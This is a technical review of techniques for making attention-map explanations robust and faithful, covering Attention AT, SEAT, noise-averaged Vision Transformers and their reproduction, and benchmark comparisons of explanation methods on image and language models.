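Ordinary adversarial training for text alters the word vectors. Kitada and Iyatomi (2021), in *Attention Meets Perturbations*, alter the scores z that go into softmax. They use the recurrent model of Jain and Wallace, which has a single attention layer. At each training step, Attention AT computes the gradient g of the loss L with respect to the scores and takes one step of length ε in that direction:

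r = ε g / ‖g‖

The model then trains to reduce the loss at both the original and the altered scores:

L(z) + λL(z + r), with λ = 1

In the film-review example, "the", "plot" and "drags" have attention scores of 0, 1 and 2, and the classifier would output 0, 1 and −2 for each word alone. If the review is negative, the most damaging change moves attention from "drags" to "plot". With ε = 0.5, r is (0.06, 0.32, −0.38), the weights become 0.11, 0.38 and 0.51, and the output rises from −1.10 to −0.65.

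For small ε, this loss roughly penalises the size of g. With one attention layer and a linear classifier, g is proportional to aᵢ(cᵢ − s), which doesn't include how quickly the attention scores change with the input. The method therefore doesn't directly stop a small edit from changing the map.

A variant called Attention iAT builds the change to each word's score from the differences between that score and all the others. It scales the list of differences for word t to a unit vector dₜ, then searches for coefficients αₜ with a total length of at most ε. The change is rₜ = αₜ · dₜ. Kitada and Iyatomi say that this makes training more effective when scores are close together. But as the equations are written, Attention iAT and the original method can reach exactly the same changes, because αₜ = rₜdₜ produces any rₜ without using more of the allowed length. Any difference in their results would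 then have to come from the implementation or from chance.

The table gives each model's performance and the Pearson correlation between its attention weights and gradient importance. The bAbI questions require combining two facts from a short story.

| Training | SST F1 | SST correlation | IMDb F1 | IMDb correlation | bAbI accuracy | bAbI correlation |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 79.3 | 0.65 | 88.8 | 0.79 | 45.1 | 0.46 |
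| Adversarial, word vectors | 79.6 | 0.65 | 89.7 | 0.84 | 79.5 | 0.66 |
| Random noise on scores | 81.9 | 0.53 | 89.8 | 0.63 | 80.6 | 0.58 |
| Attention AT | 81.7 | 0.85 | 90.0 | 0.82 | 82.3 | 0.63 |
| Attention iAT | 82.2 | 0.88 | 90.2 | 0.86 | 85.4 | 0.71 |

*Results from Kitada and Iyatomi.*

Attention iAT had the best or joint best performance on nine of ten datasets. Adding random noise to the attention scores achieved most of the same gain, so choosing the worst direction for the perturbation seems to matter little for accuracy. It matters more for how well attention agrees with gradients. Attention AT raised this correlation on nine datasets and Attention iAT raised it on all ten, while random noise lowered it on eight.

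The earlier gradient formula, aᵢ[∇cᵢ + (cᵢ − s)∇zᵢ], suggests a reason for the higher correlation. Attention AT shrinks aᵢ(cᵢ − s), leaving mostly aᵢ∇cᵢ, which follows the attention weight more closely. This can't be the whole explanation, because random noise should then also raise the correlation, though by less, and it usually lowered it.

Kitada and Iyatomi did not test whether small edits to the text change the attention map less after this training. They found that performance stayed almost constant as they increased ε, but ε sets the strength of the training, so this result does not measure the map's stability. Their later virtual adversarial version replaces the correct label with the model's own prediction when it searches for r, so it can also learn from unlabelled text.

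### SEAT: training a replacement for the weights

Hu, Liu and colleagues (2022), in *SEAT*, define what a stable substitute for attention should do and then train one. Let a be the ordinary attention weights for input x, b the replacement, and y(x, b) the prediction the model makes with it. The replacement must meet three conditions for every input:

- The prediction stays close to the original: D₁(y(x, b), y(x, a)) ≤ γ.
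- The k tokens with the most weight largely stay the same: Vₖ(b, a) ≥ β, where Vₖ is the top-k overlap divided by k.
- Changing the replacement slightly barely affects the prediction: D₂(y(x, b), y(x, b + δ)) ≤ α for every δ with ‖δ‖ ≤ R.

D₁ and D₂ are measures of the difference between two predictions. Gradient descent can't optimise Vₖ, because the overlap only changes in jumps. SEAT therefore uses a smoother substitute, which adds up |aᵢ − bᵢ| over the top k tokens of a, does the same over the top k tokens of b, and divides the total by 2k. If a is (0.09, 0.24, 0.67), b is (0.30, 0.10, 0.60) and k = 2, the sums are 0.21 and 0.28, so this loss is 0.49/4 ≈ 0.12. The full objective is

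minimise over b: D₁(y(x, b), y(x, a)) + λ₁ max D₂(y(x, b), y(x, b + δ)) + λ₂ Lₜₒₚₖ(a, b)

Training alternates between searching for the δ that changes the prediction most, moving δ back inside the permitted radius whenever it leaves, and updating b to lower the objective. Hu and colleagues use k = 7, λ₁ = 1 and λ₂ = 1,000. Their printed algorithm has the wrong sign on the last two terms, so anyone implementing SEAT should follow the objective. The search resembles adversarial training, and the protection of the top k tokens resembles R2ET.

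The stability condition applies to the prediction. With a linear classifier, adding δ to the weights changes the output by Σδᵢcᵢ, whatever b is. If the rest of the model stays fixed, b can affect the condition only through the conversion of the output to a probability, which is less sensitive to changes in the output when the model is confident. The condition therefore favours confident predictions and doesn't limit how much b changes when someone edits the text.

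Hu and colleagues nevertheless found that the map became much more stable. They added random noise to one word's vector and calculated the Jensen–Shannon divergence between the attention weights before and after.

| Training, with BERT | Emotion | SST | Hate speech | Rotten Tomatoes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary attention | 0.024 | 0.005 | 0.036 | 0.010 |
| Adversarial, word vectors | 0.085 | 0.267 | 0.170 | 0.510 |
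| Attention AT | 0.067 | 0.005 | 0.031 | 0.041 |
| Attention iAT | 0.096 | 0.129 | 0.074 | 0.108 |
| SEAT | <0.00001 | <0.00001 | <0.00001 | <0.00001 |

*Change in attention under noise of size 0.001, from Hu and colleagues. Lower is more robust.*

SEAT's F1 was within 0.01 of ordinary attention's on three of these datasets, and on hate speech it was 0.545, up from 0.493 with ordinary attention. These experiments put a separate attention layer on top of BERT, so they don't measure the stability of the attention inside the transformer.

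Hu and colleagues also ran the missing test of Attention AT, using three encoders and four datasets. Attention AT made the map less stable than ordinary attention in nine of the 12 cases, and Attention iAT did so in all 12. With BERT at 50 times the noise, however, Attention AT's map was more stable than the ordinary one on three of the four datasets. Hu and colleagues wrote their own implementations of these methods and did not reproduce the gain in accuracy on SST.

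SEAT's attention also varied less than ordinary attention between models trained from different random seeds, on three datasets with a recurrent encoder. For the sentence "This film is just plain horrible", changing the seed shifted ordinary attention by 0.008 and SEAT's by 0.0000065. If all the runs copied the same reference attention, that alone would make their attention more similar.

Several inconsistencies make SEAT's numbers hard to trust:

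- Hu and colleagues also replaced words with synonyms. For SEAT and most of the alternatives, the reported changes in attention match those for random noise of size 0.05 to every digit. Two different experiments would not produce this, so one set is probably a copying error.
- For random noise on attention, the reported change on the Emotion dataset is 0.039 at noise levels of 0.005, 0.01 and 0.05. A tenfold increase in noise should have had some effect.
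- With a bidirectional LSTM on SST, SEAT's change in attention is 0.00000016 in the main results but 0.028 in a test of its separate components at the same noise level.
- Hu and colleagues report changes in the prediction as total variation distance, which cannot exceed 1, but some values are above 20.

The ablation results also fit poorly with the SEAT paper's explanation of why the method works. With a recurrent encoder on SST, the stability term alone reduced the change in attention only from 0.025 to 0.017, while the top-k term alone reduced it to 0.00000008. But the top-k term pulls SEAT's replacement weights towards the ordinary attention weights, which are much less stable. If the replacement weights closely matched the ordinary ones on both the original and the noisy text, they should change about as much.

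### Averaging attention maps over noise

Faithful Vision Transformers, from the same group, apply the idea behind SmoothGrad to attention. Hu, Liu and colleagues (2023), in *Improving Interpretation Faithfulness for Vision Transformers*, leave the trained transformer unchanged and process each image as follows:

1. Add Gaussian noise with standard deviation σ to every pixel value.
2. Remove the noise with a pretrained diffusion model, a network that learned to turn noise into images step by step. The method starts at the step whose noise level matches σ. For σ = 8/255, this takes 45 steps.
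3. Run the transformer on the cleaned image and record its attention map and prediction.
4. Repeat with fresh noise and average the maps.

Averaging limits how fast a map can change, even if the attention itself changes abruptly. Suppose a patch's weight jumps from 0 to 1 when a pixel crosses a threshold. The weight averaged over the noise rises smoothly, with a slope of at most 0.4/σ. The same limit applies to any weight between 0 and 1, so it holds for softmax attention regardless of the output's curvature.

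Hu and colleagues turn this into a guarantee. They call a transformer faithful within radius R if, for every altered image x′ with ‖x − x′‖ ≤ R, at least a share β of the top-k patches stay in the top k and the distribution of predictions changes by at most γ. This is a definition of robustness, although they call it faithfulness.

The proof relies on the overlap between the noisy copies of x and those of x′. Rényi divergence of order α measures how easily one can tell two distributions apart, and for these copies it is

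α‖x − x′‖² / (2σ²)

No later computation can increase it, so the denoiser and the transformer can't make the averaged maps any easier to tell apart. Let D* be the smallest divergence between two maps that breaks the top-k condition. The condition must then hold whenever

‖x − x′‖ < σ√(2D*/α)

D* depends on how close the competing patches' weights are. When α = 2 and no patch may leave the top k, D* = −ln(2h + the sum of all the other weights), where h is the harmonic mean of the weights ranked k and k + 1. For the peaked map from earlier, (0.50, 0.30, 0.15, 0.05), with k = 2, the harmonic mean of 0.30 and 0.15 is 0.20, so D* = −ln(0.40 + 0.55) ≈ 0.051 and the radius is 0.23σ. For the flat map (0.28, 0.26, 0.24, 0.22), the radius is only 0.03σ. Allowing some patches to leave the top k can give a larger radius.

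These radii are tiny for a real image. At σ = 8/255, a radius of 0.23σ is 0.0072, measured over all 150,528 values of a 224 × 224 colour image. An attacker who changes every value equally can change each by about 0.005/255 within that radius. The main experiments allow changes of up to 8/255 per value, 1,700 times as much, so the guarantee in this example wouldn't cover them. The paper's text gives a radius smaller by a factor of d, the number of values, when each value is limited separately. Its own theorem needs only a factor of √d, which is used here.

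The guarantee also requires the map to be non-negative and sum to one, and it holds for the exact average over infinitely many noisy copies, which a finite number of copies only estimates. Hu and colleagues mention 100,000 repetitions, which would take about nine hours for one image at their reported 0.32 seconds per image if run one at a time.

They tested how tight the guarantee is by searching for attacks beyond the calculated radius. They found successful attacks for 23% of images at 1.5 times the radius and 64% at twice the radius. These attacks changed the predicted class, so they don't show the perturbation size at which the top-k patches begin to change.

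### The 2025 reproduction

Kurek, Trejter and colleagues (2025), in *[Re] Improving Interpretation Faithfulness for Vision Transformers*, checked the mathematics and the experiments. They examined two theorems and could not verify either as written. Their counterexample to the theorem about predictions affects only the boundary case, and replacing "at most" with "less than" fixes the problem.

They also found that the top-k proof minimises the divergence over maps that keep the condition, when it should minimise over maps that break it. They replace its formula with one from earlier work, which the examples above use. The error seems to be mostly in the wording, because solving the corrected problem with the two distributions in the opposite order gives the original formula. For the peaked map, the original formula gives a radius of 0.22σ, and the replacement gives 0.23σ. The corrected theorem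 mistakenly states an upper limit on σ², where its proof gives a lower one.

The experiments attack each image with an ordinary search for changes that raise the model's error, then compare the explanation map with a hand-drawn outline of the object. The score is the area where the two regions overlap divided by the total area they cover together, averaged over object and background. The table covers attacked images, with and without denoising. Kurek and colleagues averaged two noisy copies per image.

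| Map | ViT | ViT, denoised | DeiT | DeiT, denoised |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Raw attention | 0.43 | 0.46 | 0.44 | 0.38 |
| Rollout | 0.52 | 0.58 | 0.48 | 0.47 |
| Grad-CAM | 0.42 | 0.47 | 0.39 | 0.47 |
| Layer-wise relevance propagation | 0.40 | 0.41 | 0.37 | 0.36 |
| Chefer and colleagues' method | 0.52 | 0.58 | 0.46 | 0.60 |
| Attribution Rollout | 0.53 | 0.60 | 0.45 | 0.61 |

*Overlap with the object's outline under attack, from Kurek and colleagues. Higher is better.*

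The main finding held up. Without an attack, the method of Chefer and colleagues scored 0.62 on ViT. The attack lowered this to 0.52, and denoising raised it to 0.58, recovering more than half of the loss. For rollout, the three scores were 0.60, 0.52 and 0.58. Denoising also helped when Kurek and colleagues tested 4,000 images by removing pixels in order of importance.

Hu and colleagues present the method as an add-on for any kind of attention map, but this claim was less well supported. On DeiT, raw attention got clearly worse and rollout slightly worse. Kurek and colleagues suggest that denoising helps maps that use gradients more than those that don't. The DeiT results fit this explanation, but raw attention and rollout both improved on ViT. Attribution Rollout, which the original study did not test, gave the best results with denoising. It is a separate method from the attention rollout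 of Abnar and Zuidema, and its results don't carry over to plain rollout.

The original scores did not reproduce well. For Grad-CAM on ViT, Hu and colleagues report an overlap of 0.58 under attack, compared with 0.42 in the reproduction by Kurek and colleagues and 0.41 in earlier work without any attack. Hu and colleagues' results are also more regular than separate measurements usually are. On nearly every measure except classification accuracy, each method scores exactly 0.02 above the previous one, and denoising adds exactly 0.03. Kurek and colleagues never received the current code and worked from an outdated demonstration notebook, which may explain some of the differences. I would still rely on their numbers over the original ones.

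Even the reproduction is limited evidence of robustness in the sense used here. It compares maps with outlines, not with the maps from before the attack, and it doesn't require the prediction to stay the same. The attack also seems to target the transformer without its denoiser. An attacker who knew about the denoiser could search for changes that survive it.

Denoising was expensive. Running each method once on the 4,276 test images with ViT gave the following costs.

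| Map | Time | Time, denoised | Energy | Energy, denoised |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Raw attention | 59 min | 10.1 h | 0.36 MJ | 6.0 MJ |
| Rollout | 57 min | 10.1 h | 0.56 MJ | 6.6 MJ |
| Chefer and colleagues' method | 56 min | 10.1 h | 0.96 MJ | 4.6 MJ |

*Costs on half of an A100 graphics processor, from Kurek and colleagues.*

Each image takes about 0.8 seconds without denoising and 8.5 seconds with it. For raw attention, denoising raised estimated emissions from 38 to 617 grams of CO₂, based on the average for Dutch electricity. The energy measurements vary a lot between methods that took the same time, so the tenfold increase in runtime is the more reliable figure. Hu and colleagues describe their method as efficient enough for large-scale use, but Kurek and colleagues dispute this. The denoising code handled only one image at a time, so better software could reduce its runtime and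 energy use.

### Choosing between the methods

| | Attention AT | SEAT | Faithful Vision Transformers |
|---|---|---|---|
| What it changes | Attention scores | Attention weights | Input image |
| Closest gradient technique | Adversarial training | Adversarial training and R2ET | SmoothGrad |
| Retraining | Yes | Yes | No, but needs a diffusion model |
| Extra cost in training | One gradient step on the scores | Several search steps per update | None |
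| Extra cost per explanation | None | None | About 10 times the runtime with two noisy copies |
| Guaranteed stability of the map | None | None | Top-k overlap within a small radius |

Training SEAT lowers the average penalty for breaking the conditions in its definition, but it doesn't guarantee that a particular input meets them, and nobody checks this afterwards. Attention AT adds little computation in a model with one attention layer at the end, because the extra step doesn't rerun the encoder. In a transformer with 12 layers, changing the scores in an early layer would mean recomputing every layer after it.

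For a pretrained image transformer, averaging over noise is the most practical of these methods, provided that a check on that model first shows it improves the chosen map. Kurek and colleagues suggest reducing the computation with a smaller denoiser trained to imitate the large one, or with a diffusion model that needs only three to five steps. A faster denoiser would not enlarge the guaranteed radius at a given σ. A larger radius would require more noise, which removes more detail from the image, or a map with wider gaps between its patch scores.

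## Whether a stable attention map is also an informative one

A uniform attention map never changes, so its sensitivity R is zero, but a reader learns nothing from it about the prediction. A technique that flattens attention can therefore improve a robustness score without improving the explanation. This is a realistic concern because the adversarially trained softmax network of Mehrpanah and colleagues had almost uniform attention on Imagenette.

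Yeh, Hsieh and colleagues (2019), in *On the (In)fidelity and Sensitivity of Explanations*, make this point about explanations in general. The one with the lowest possible sensitivity is a "vacuous constant explanation", so they pair sensitivity with a second measure:

infidelity = average of (Iᵀφ − [f(x) − f(x − I)])²

Here φ is the map, f is the model's output, and I is a change to the input that is large enough to matter. A good map predicts how much the output falls when I is subtracted from the input. Suppose f(x) = 2x₁, the input is (1, 1), and I removes one of the two features. The output falls by 2 if I removes the first feature and by 0 if it removes the second. The map (2, 0) predicts both falls exactly, so its infidelity is 0. The best uniform map, (1, 1), is off by 1 each time, so its infidelity is 1.

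Stability and faithfulness can improve together. Yeh and colleagues averaged explanations over nearby inputs, as SmoothGrad does, and in most cases this lowered both sensitivity and infidelity, as long as they didn't smooth too much.

### A benchmark of image classifiers

*Does Explainability Transfer?* (Nishankar, Pathirana and colleagues, 2026) compared 13 explanation methods on eight pretrained image classifiers, using the same 1,000 photographs for each. The classifiers were ResNet-50, ViT-B/16 and six newer models (Swin-B, PVT-v2, MaxViT, MobileViT and two sizes of EfficientViT). The methods were six based on gradients, two versions of Grad-CAM, attention rollout, AttnLRP, and three that hide parts of the image. Only ViT-B/16 has the classification token that rollout needs, so all of the benchmark's rollout results come from that one network.

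Maximum sensitivity is the largest change in the map across three small random changes to the image. Sparseness is near zero when all pixels have similar scores. The two faithfulness measures compare the map with how the model's output changes when experimenters alter parts of the image. The pointing game score is the share of images in which the highest-scoring pixel falls inside a box around the object. Choosing pixels at random would score about 0.61.

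| Method | Maximum sensitivity | Sparseness | Faithfulness correlation | Faithfulness estimate | Pointing game |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rollout | 0.090 | 0.126 | −0.023 | −0.120 | 0.64 |
| RISE | 0.186 | 0.023 | −0.006 | 0.089 | 0.73 |
| SmoothGrad | 0.699 | 0.406 | −0.004 | −0.034 | 0.85 |
| AttnLRP | 0.926 | 0.692 | −0.009 | −0.025 | 0.83 |
| Grad-CAM | 1.939 | 0.706 | −0.001 | 0.013 | 0.93 |
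| Plain gradient | 2.692 | 0.640 | −0.027 | −0.050 | 0.65 |
| Grad-CAM++ | 17.176 | 0.593 | 0.023 | 0.015 | 0.49 |

*Seven of the 13 methods on ViT-B/16, from Nishankar and colleagues. Lower sensitivity is more robust; higher faithfulness and pointing-game scores are better.*

Rollout was the most stable of the 13 methods on this network and had the lowest faithfulness estimate. Its highest-scoring pixel fell on the object barely more often than a randomly chosen pixel would. *Architecture-Aware Explanation Auditing for Industrial Visual Inspection* (2026) argues that rollout closely reflects how a transformer routes information. Rollout produces the same map for every class, which puts it at a disadvantage in a test about the predicted class.

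RISE hides random parts of the image and averages the masks, weighting each by the model's score for that masked image. Its maps were even flatter than rollout's and nearly as stable, yet it had the highest faithfulness estimate on ViT-B/16. Small differences in a nearly flat map can still rank the patches usefully, so flatness is a reason to check a map but doesn't prove that it's uninformative.

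The faithfulness correlation can't settle whether a stable map is also informative. It was computed by altering 224 values at a time in an image of 50,176 pixels, and single-image scores typically varied by about 0.23, ten times the size of rollout's average. Across the eight networks, Nishankar and colleagues found no significant difference between the methods on this measure (p = 0.57). The test excluded rollout and AttnLRP because they don't run on every network. The faithfulness estimate separated the methods somewhat better, but not significantly after correction for multiple tests (p = 0.055). Rollout's slightly negative correlation is therefore not evidence that its maps are misleading.

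Grad-CAM++ scored 17.18 on ViT-B/16 and 0.19 on ResNet-50, a ninetyfold difference. Nishankar and colleagues warn that these averages come from a single random seed and that a few extreme images dominate some of them. When they reran the two Grad-CAM methods on 100 images, Grad-CAM++ on ViT-B/16 had a mean of 18.1 but a median of 2.03, and the worst image scored 523. Going by the medians, Grad-CAM++ is about ten times less stable on the transformer. The rerun also used a different implementation, which lowered plain Grad-CAM's mean on ViT-B/16 from 1.94 to 0.27. They did not rerun rollout, so its mean of 0.090 has no corresponding median.

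Nishankar and colleagues say that they rescaled every map to run from 0 to 1 before scoring it. But with a sparseness of 0.023, two random pixels of a rescaled RISE map would differ by less than 0.05 on average, which is hard to believe of a smooth map that covers the whole range. They may not have used the rescaled maps for every measure. If they computed sensitivity on the original maps, the constant background in rollout's maps makes them look more stable.

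### Whether the top feature supports the prediction

Attention weights are never negative, so people tend to read the highest one as support for the prediction. Liu, Li and colleagues (2022), in *Rethinking Attention-Model Explainability through Faithfulness Violation Test*, check this by removing the feature with the largest weight and measuring

ΔC = confidence in the predicted class before removal − confidence after

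A violation occurs if the weight and ΔC have opposite signs. In the film-review example, attention passes because "drags", the word with the highest weight, supports the negative prediction. It would fail if "plot" had the highest weight.

Liu and colleagues tested nine methods on nine datasets and averaged the results over three ways of removing a feature: cutting it out, setting its attention to zero, and replacing it with a blank. Their two transformers answered questions about images, and the other models were mostly recurrent or convolutional text classifiers with an attention layer. The last column shows the result of a deletion test, which is the average fall in confidence after removing the top 5% to 50% of features.

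| Method | Violations, other models | Violations, transformers | Fall in confidence, transformers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random scores | 43% | 47% | 0.03 |
| Raw attention | 31% | 45% | 0.14 |
| Attention × size of value vector | 24% | 42% | 0.15 |
| Rollout | – | 43% | 0.07 |
| Layer-wise relevance propagation, last layer | – | 46% | 0.15 |
| Input × gradient | 12% | 50% | 0.09 |
| Integrated Gradients | 10% | 42% | 0.12 |
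| Attention × gradient, last layer | 7% | 29% | 0.13 |
| Relevance × gradient, all layers | – | 27% | 0.19 |
| Attention × gradient, all layers | – | 21% | 0.32 |

*Averages from Liu and colleagues. Fewer violations and a larger fall in confidence are better.*

On transformers, the feature with the most raw attention worked against the prediction almost as often as a randomly chosen one. Raw attention still did much better than random scores on the deletion test, so the full ranking carries some information even though the top feature is unreliable. Gradient-weighted attention over all layers did best on both measures, but the direction it gave for the top feature's effect was still wrong in a fifth of cases.

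Liu and colleagues attribute the failures of raw attention largely to its lack of negative values, but their own ablation only partly supports this. On AG News, multiplying attention by the gradient cut violations from 28% to 3%. Multiplying it by the absolute value of the gradient, which leaves every weight positive, cut them to 7%, so most of the improvement must come from ranking a better word first. The test also ignores the size of the effect, so a fall in confidence of 0.001 counts as much as one of 0.5.

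### Attention that persists across layers

A score for language models has "consistency" in its name but measures something other than robustness. Lan, Xu and colleagues (2025), in *Attention Consistency for LLMs Explanation*, look for input tokens that keep receiving strong attention from one layer to the next. At each step of generating text, their method does the following:

1. In each layer, it takes the highest weight m that any head gives to the input token, after sharing out the attention paid to already generated words equally among the input tokens.
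2. It replaces m with 0.8m + 0.2, so that a single layer with little attention can't cancel the token.
3. It multiplies the results over all layers and expresses each token's score in standard deviations from the average.

With three layers, a token with weights of 0.5, 0.5 and 0.5 gets 0.6³ ≈ 0.22 before the final scaling. A token with 0.9, 0.3 and 0.3 has the same total attention but gets only 0.18.

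Lan and colleagues evaluated the score on Llama 3.1-8B with 350 questions whose answers appear in an accompanying text. They first measured how highly each method ranked the words of the correct answer, on a scale where 1 is perfect. The consistency score reached 0.60, AttnLRP 0.57, rollout 0.15 and random scores 0.11. These figures use the generation step that gave the best result for each question, and someone who didn't know the answer couldn't identify that step.

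Lan and colleagues then hid up to 20% of the tokens from the model's attention, once starting with the most important and once with the least, and compared how far the generated text departed from the original. The gap between the two orders was 0.32 for both the consistency score and AttnLRP, and 0.08 for rollout. This is reasonable evidence that attention weights, combined well, can identify useful words in a modern language model. They didn't test whether the consistency score stays the same when the text is edited, so its robustness is unknown.

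Ranking the answer highly isn't quite the same as faithfulness either. In *Logic Traps in Evaluating Attribution Scores*, Ju, Zhang and colleagues (2021) trained BERT on multiple-choice questions about a text and then blanked out the questions. The model kept its original answer 64% of the time. A faithful map of this model could look wrong to a person who expects the question to matter. The same objection applies to the pointing game, since a classifier may rely on the background.

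### When a map should change

A model can reach the same output in a different way after a small edit, and a faithful map should then change. Stability is therefore not always an advantage, though this report has so far treated it as one, other things being equal. Suppose a model outputs the larger of two features. If the input moves from (1.00, 0.99) to (0.99, 1.00), the output stays at 1.00, but the gradient map switches from (1, 0) to (0, 1). Both maps are correct, even though R is 1.41, the maximum for non-negative maps.

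Ju and colleagues argue that studies of fragile explanations often overlook changes in the model's reasoning. Requiring the label to stay the same does little to keep the reasoning the same, because in a task with two classes even random reasoning gives the same label half the time. *Rethinking Stability for Attribution-based Explanations* (2022) therefore compares the change in an explanation with the change in the model's behaviour, including its internal representations, instead of only with the change in the input.

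In one sense, the objection always holds for raw attention, because a change in the weights is a change in the computation. But that change may not have affected the prediction, since a head can produce the same output from different weights. One can check by repeating the deletion test on the edited input. If removing the newly highlighted token now affects the prediction most, the change in the map reflects a change in which token the model relies on most.

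Some instability clearly comes from the method. Nishankar and colleagues trace the extreme values of Grad-CAM++ to its formula, which divides by a combination of second and third derivatives that can come close to zero. Plain Grad-CAM was stable on the same network in the rerun. Instability that correctly reflects the model can also mislead people, because a reader who saw only one of the two maps above wouldn't know that the features were nearly tied.

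### Five measurements to report together

A claim that some technique makes attention maps more robust needs at least these measurements, all on the same network:

- Sensitivity, from a directed search that holds the model's score nearly constant.
- Entropy of the map itself, to show whether the technique merely flattened it.
- A deletion test, using more than one way of removing features. Ju and colleagues could make any of three methods come first by changing how they removed words.
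- Accuracy, because a network that has learned little may have stable attention for that reason.
- Response to randomised parameters, which should change the map. *One Wave To Explain Them All* (2024) describes a version that resets the layers one after another, from the output back to the input.

The fifth measurement should include a rank measure as well as a distance, because distance alone can mislead when maps are flat. *qZACH-ViT* (2026) presents an image transformer with a built-in explanation map. After the model's parameters were fully randomised, the new map had a cosine similarity of 0.963 with the old one, a distance of only 0.27 on the scale of R. Yet the two maps' patch rankings were negatively correlated, and the overlap of their top tenths was 0.109, close to the 0.10 expected by chance. Cosine similarity alone would have suggested that the learned parameters hardly mattered.

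In an invented example, two networks classify images of four patches. For one image, the first network's attention map is (0.26, 0.25, 0.25, 0.24), and the worst small edit changes it to (0.25, 0.26, 0.24, 0.25). The second network's map changes from (0.60, 0.20, 0.15, 0.05) to (0.50, 0.30, 0.12, 0.08). With random parameters, both networks give the map (0.25, 0.25, 0.24, 0.26).

| Measurement | Flat map | Peaked map |
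|---|---|---|
| Sensitivity R | 0.04 | 0.22 |
| Entropy (maximum 1.39) | 1.39 | 1.06 |
| Fall in confidence, top patch removed | 0.02 | 0.40 |
| Fall in confidence, average patch removed | 0.10 | 0.14 |
| Accuracy of the network | 61% | 78% |
| Distance from the map with random parameters | 0.05 | 0.69 |

*Invented figures.*

The flat map scores much better than the peaked map on sensitivity but fails every other test. Its top patch matters less than an average one, and the small edit put a different patch on top, while the peaked map kept its order. The edit also moved the flat map about four fifths as far as randomising the whole network did, compared with about a third for the peaked map.
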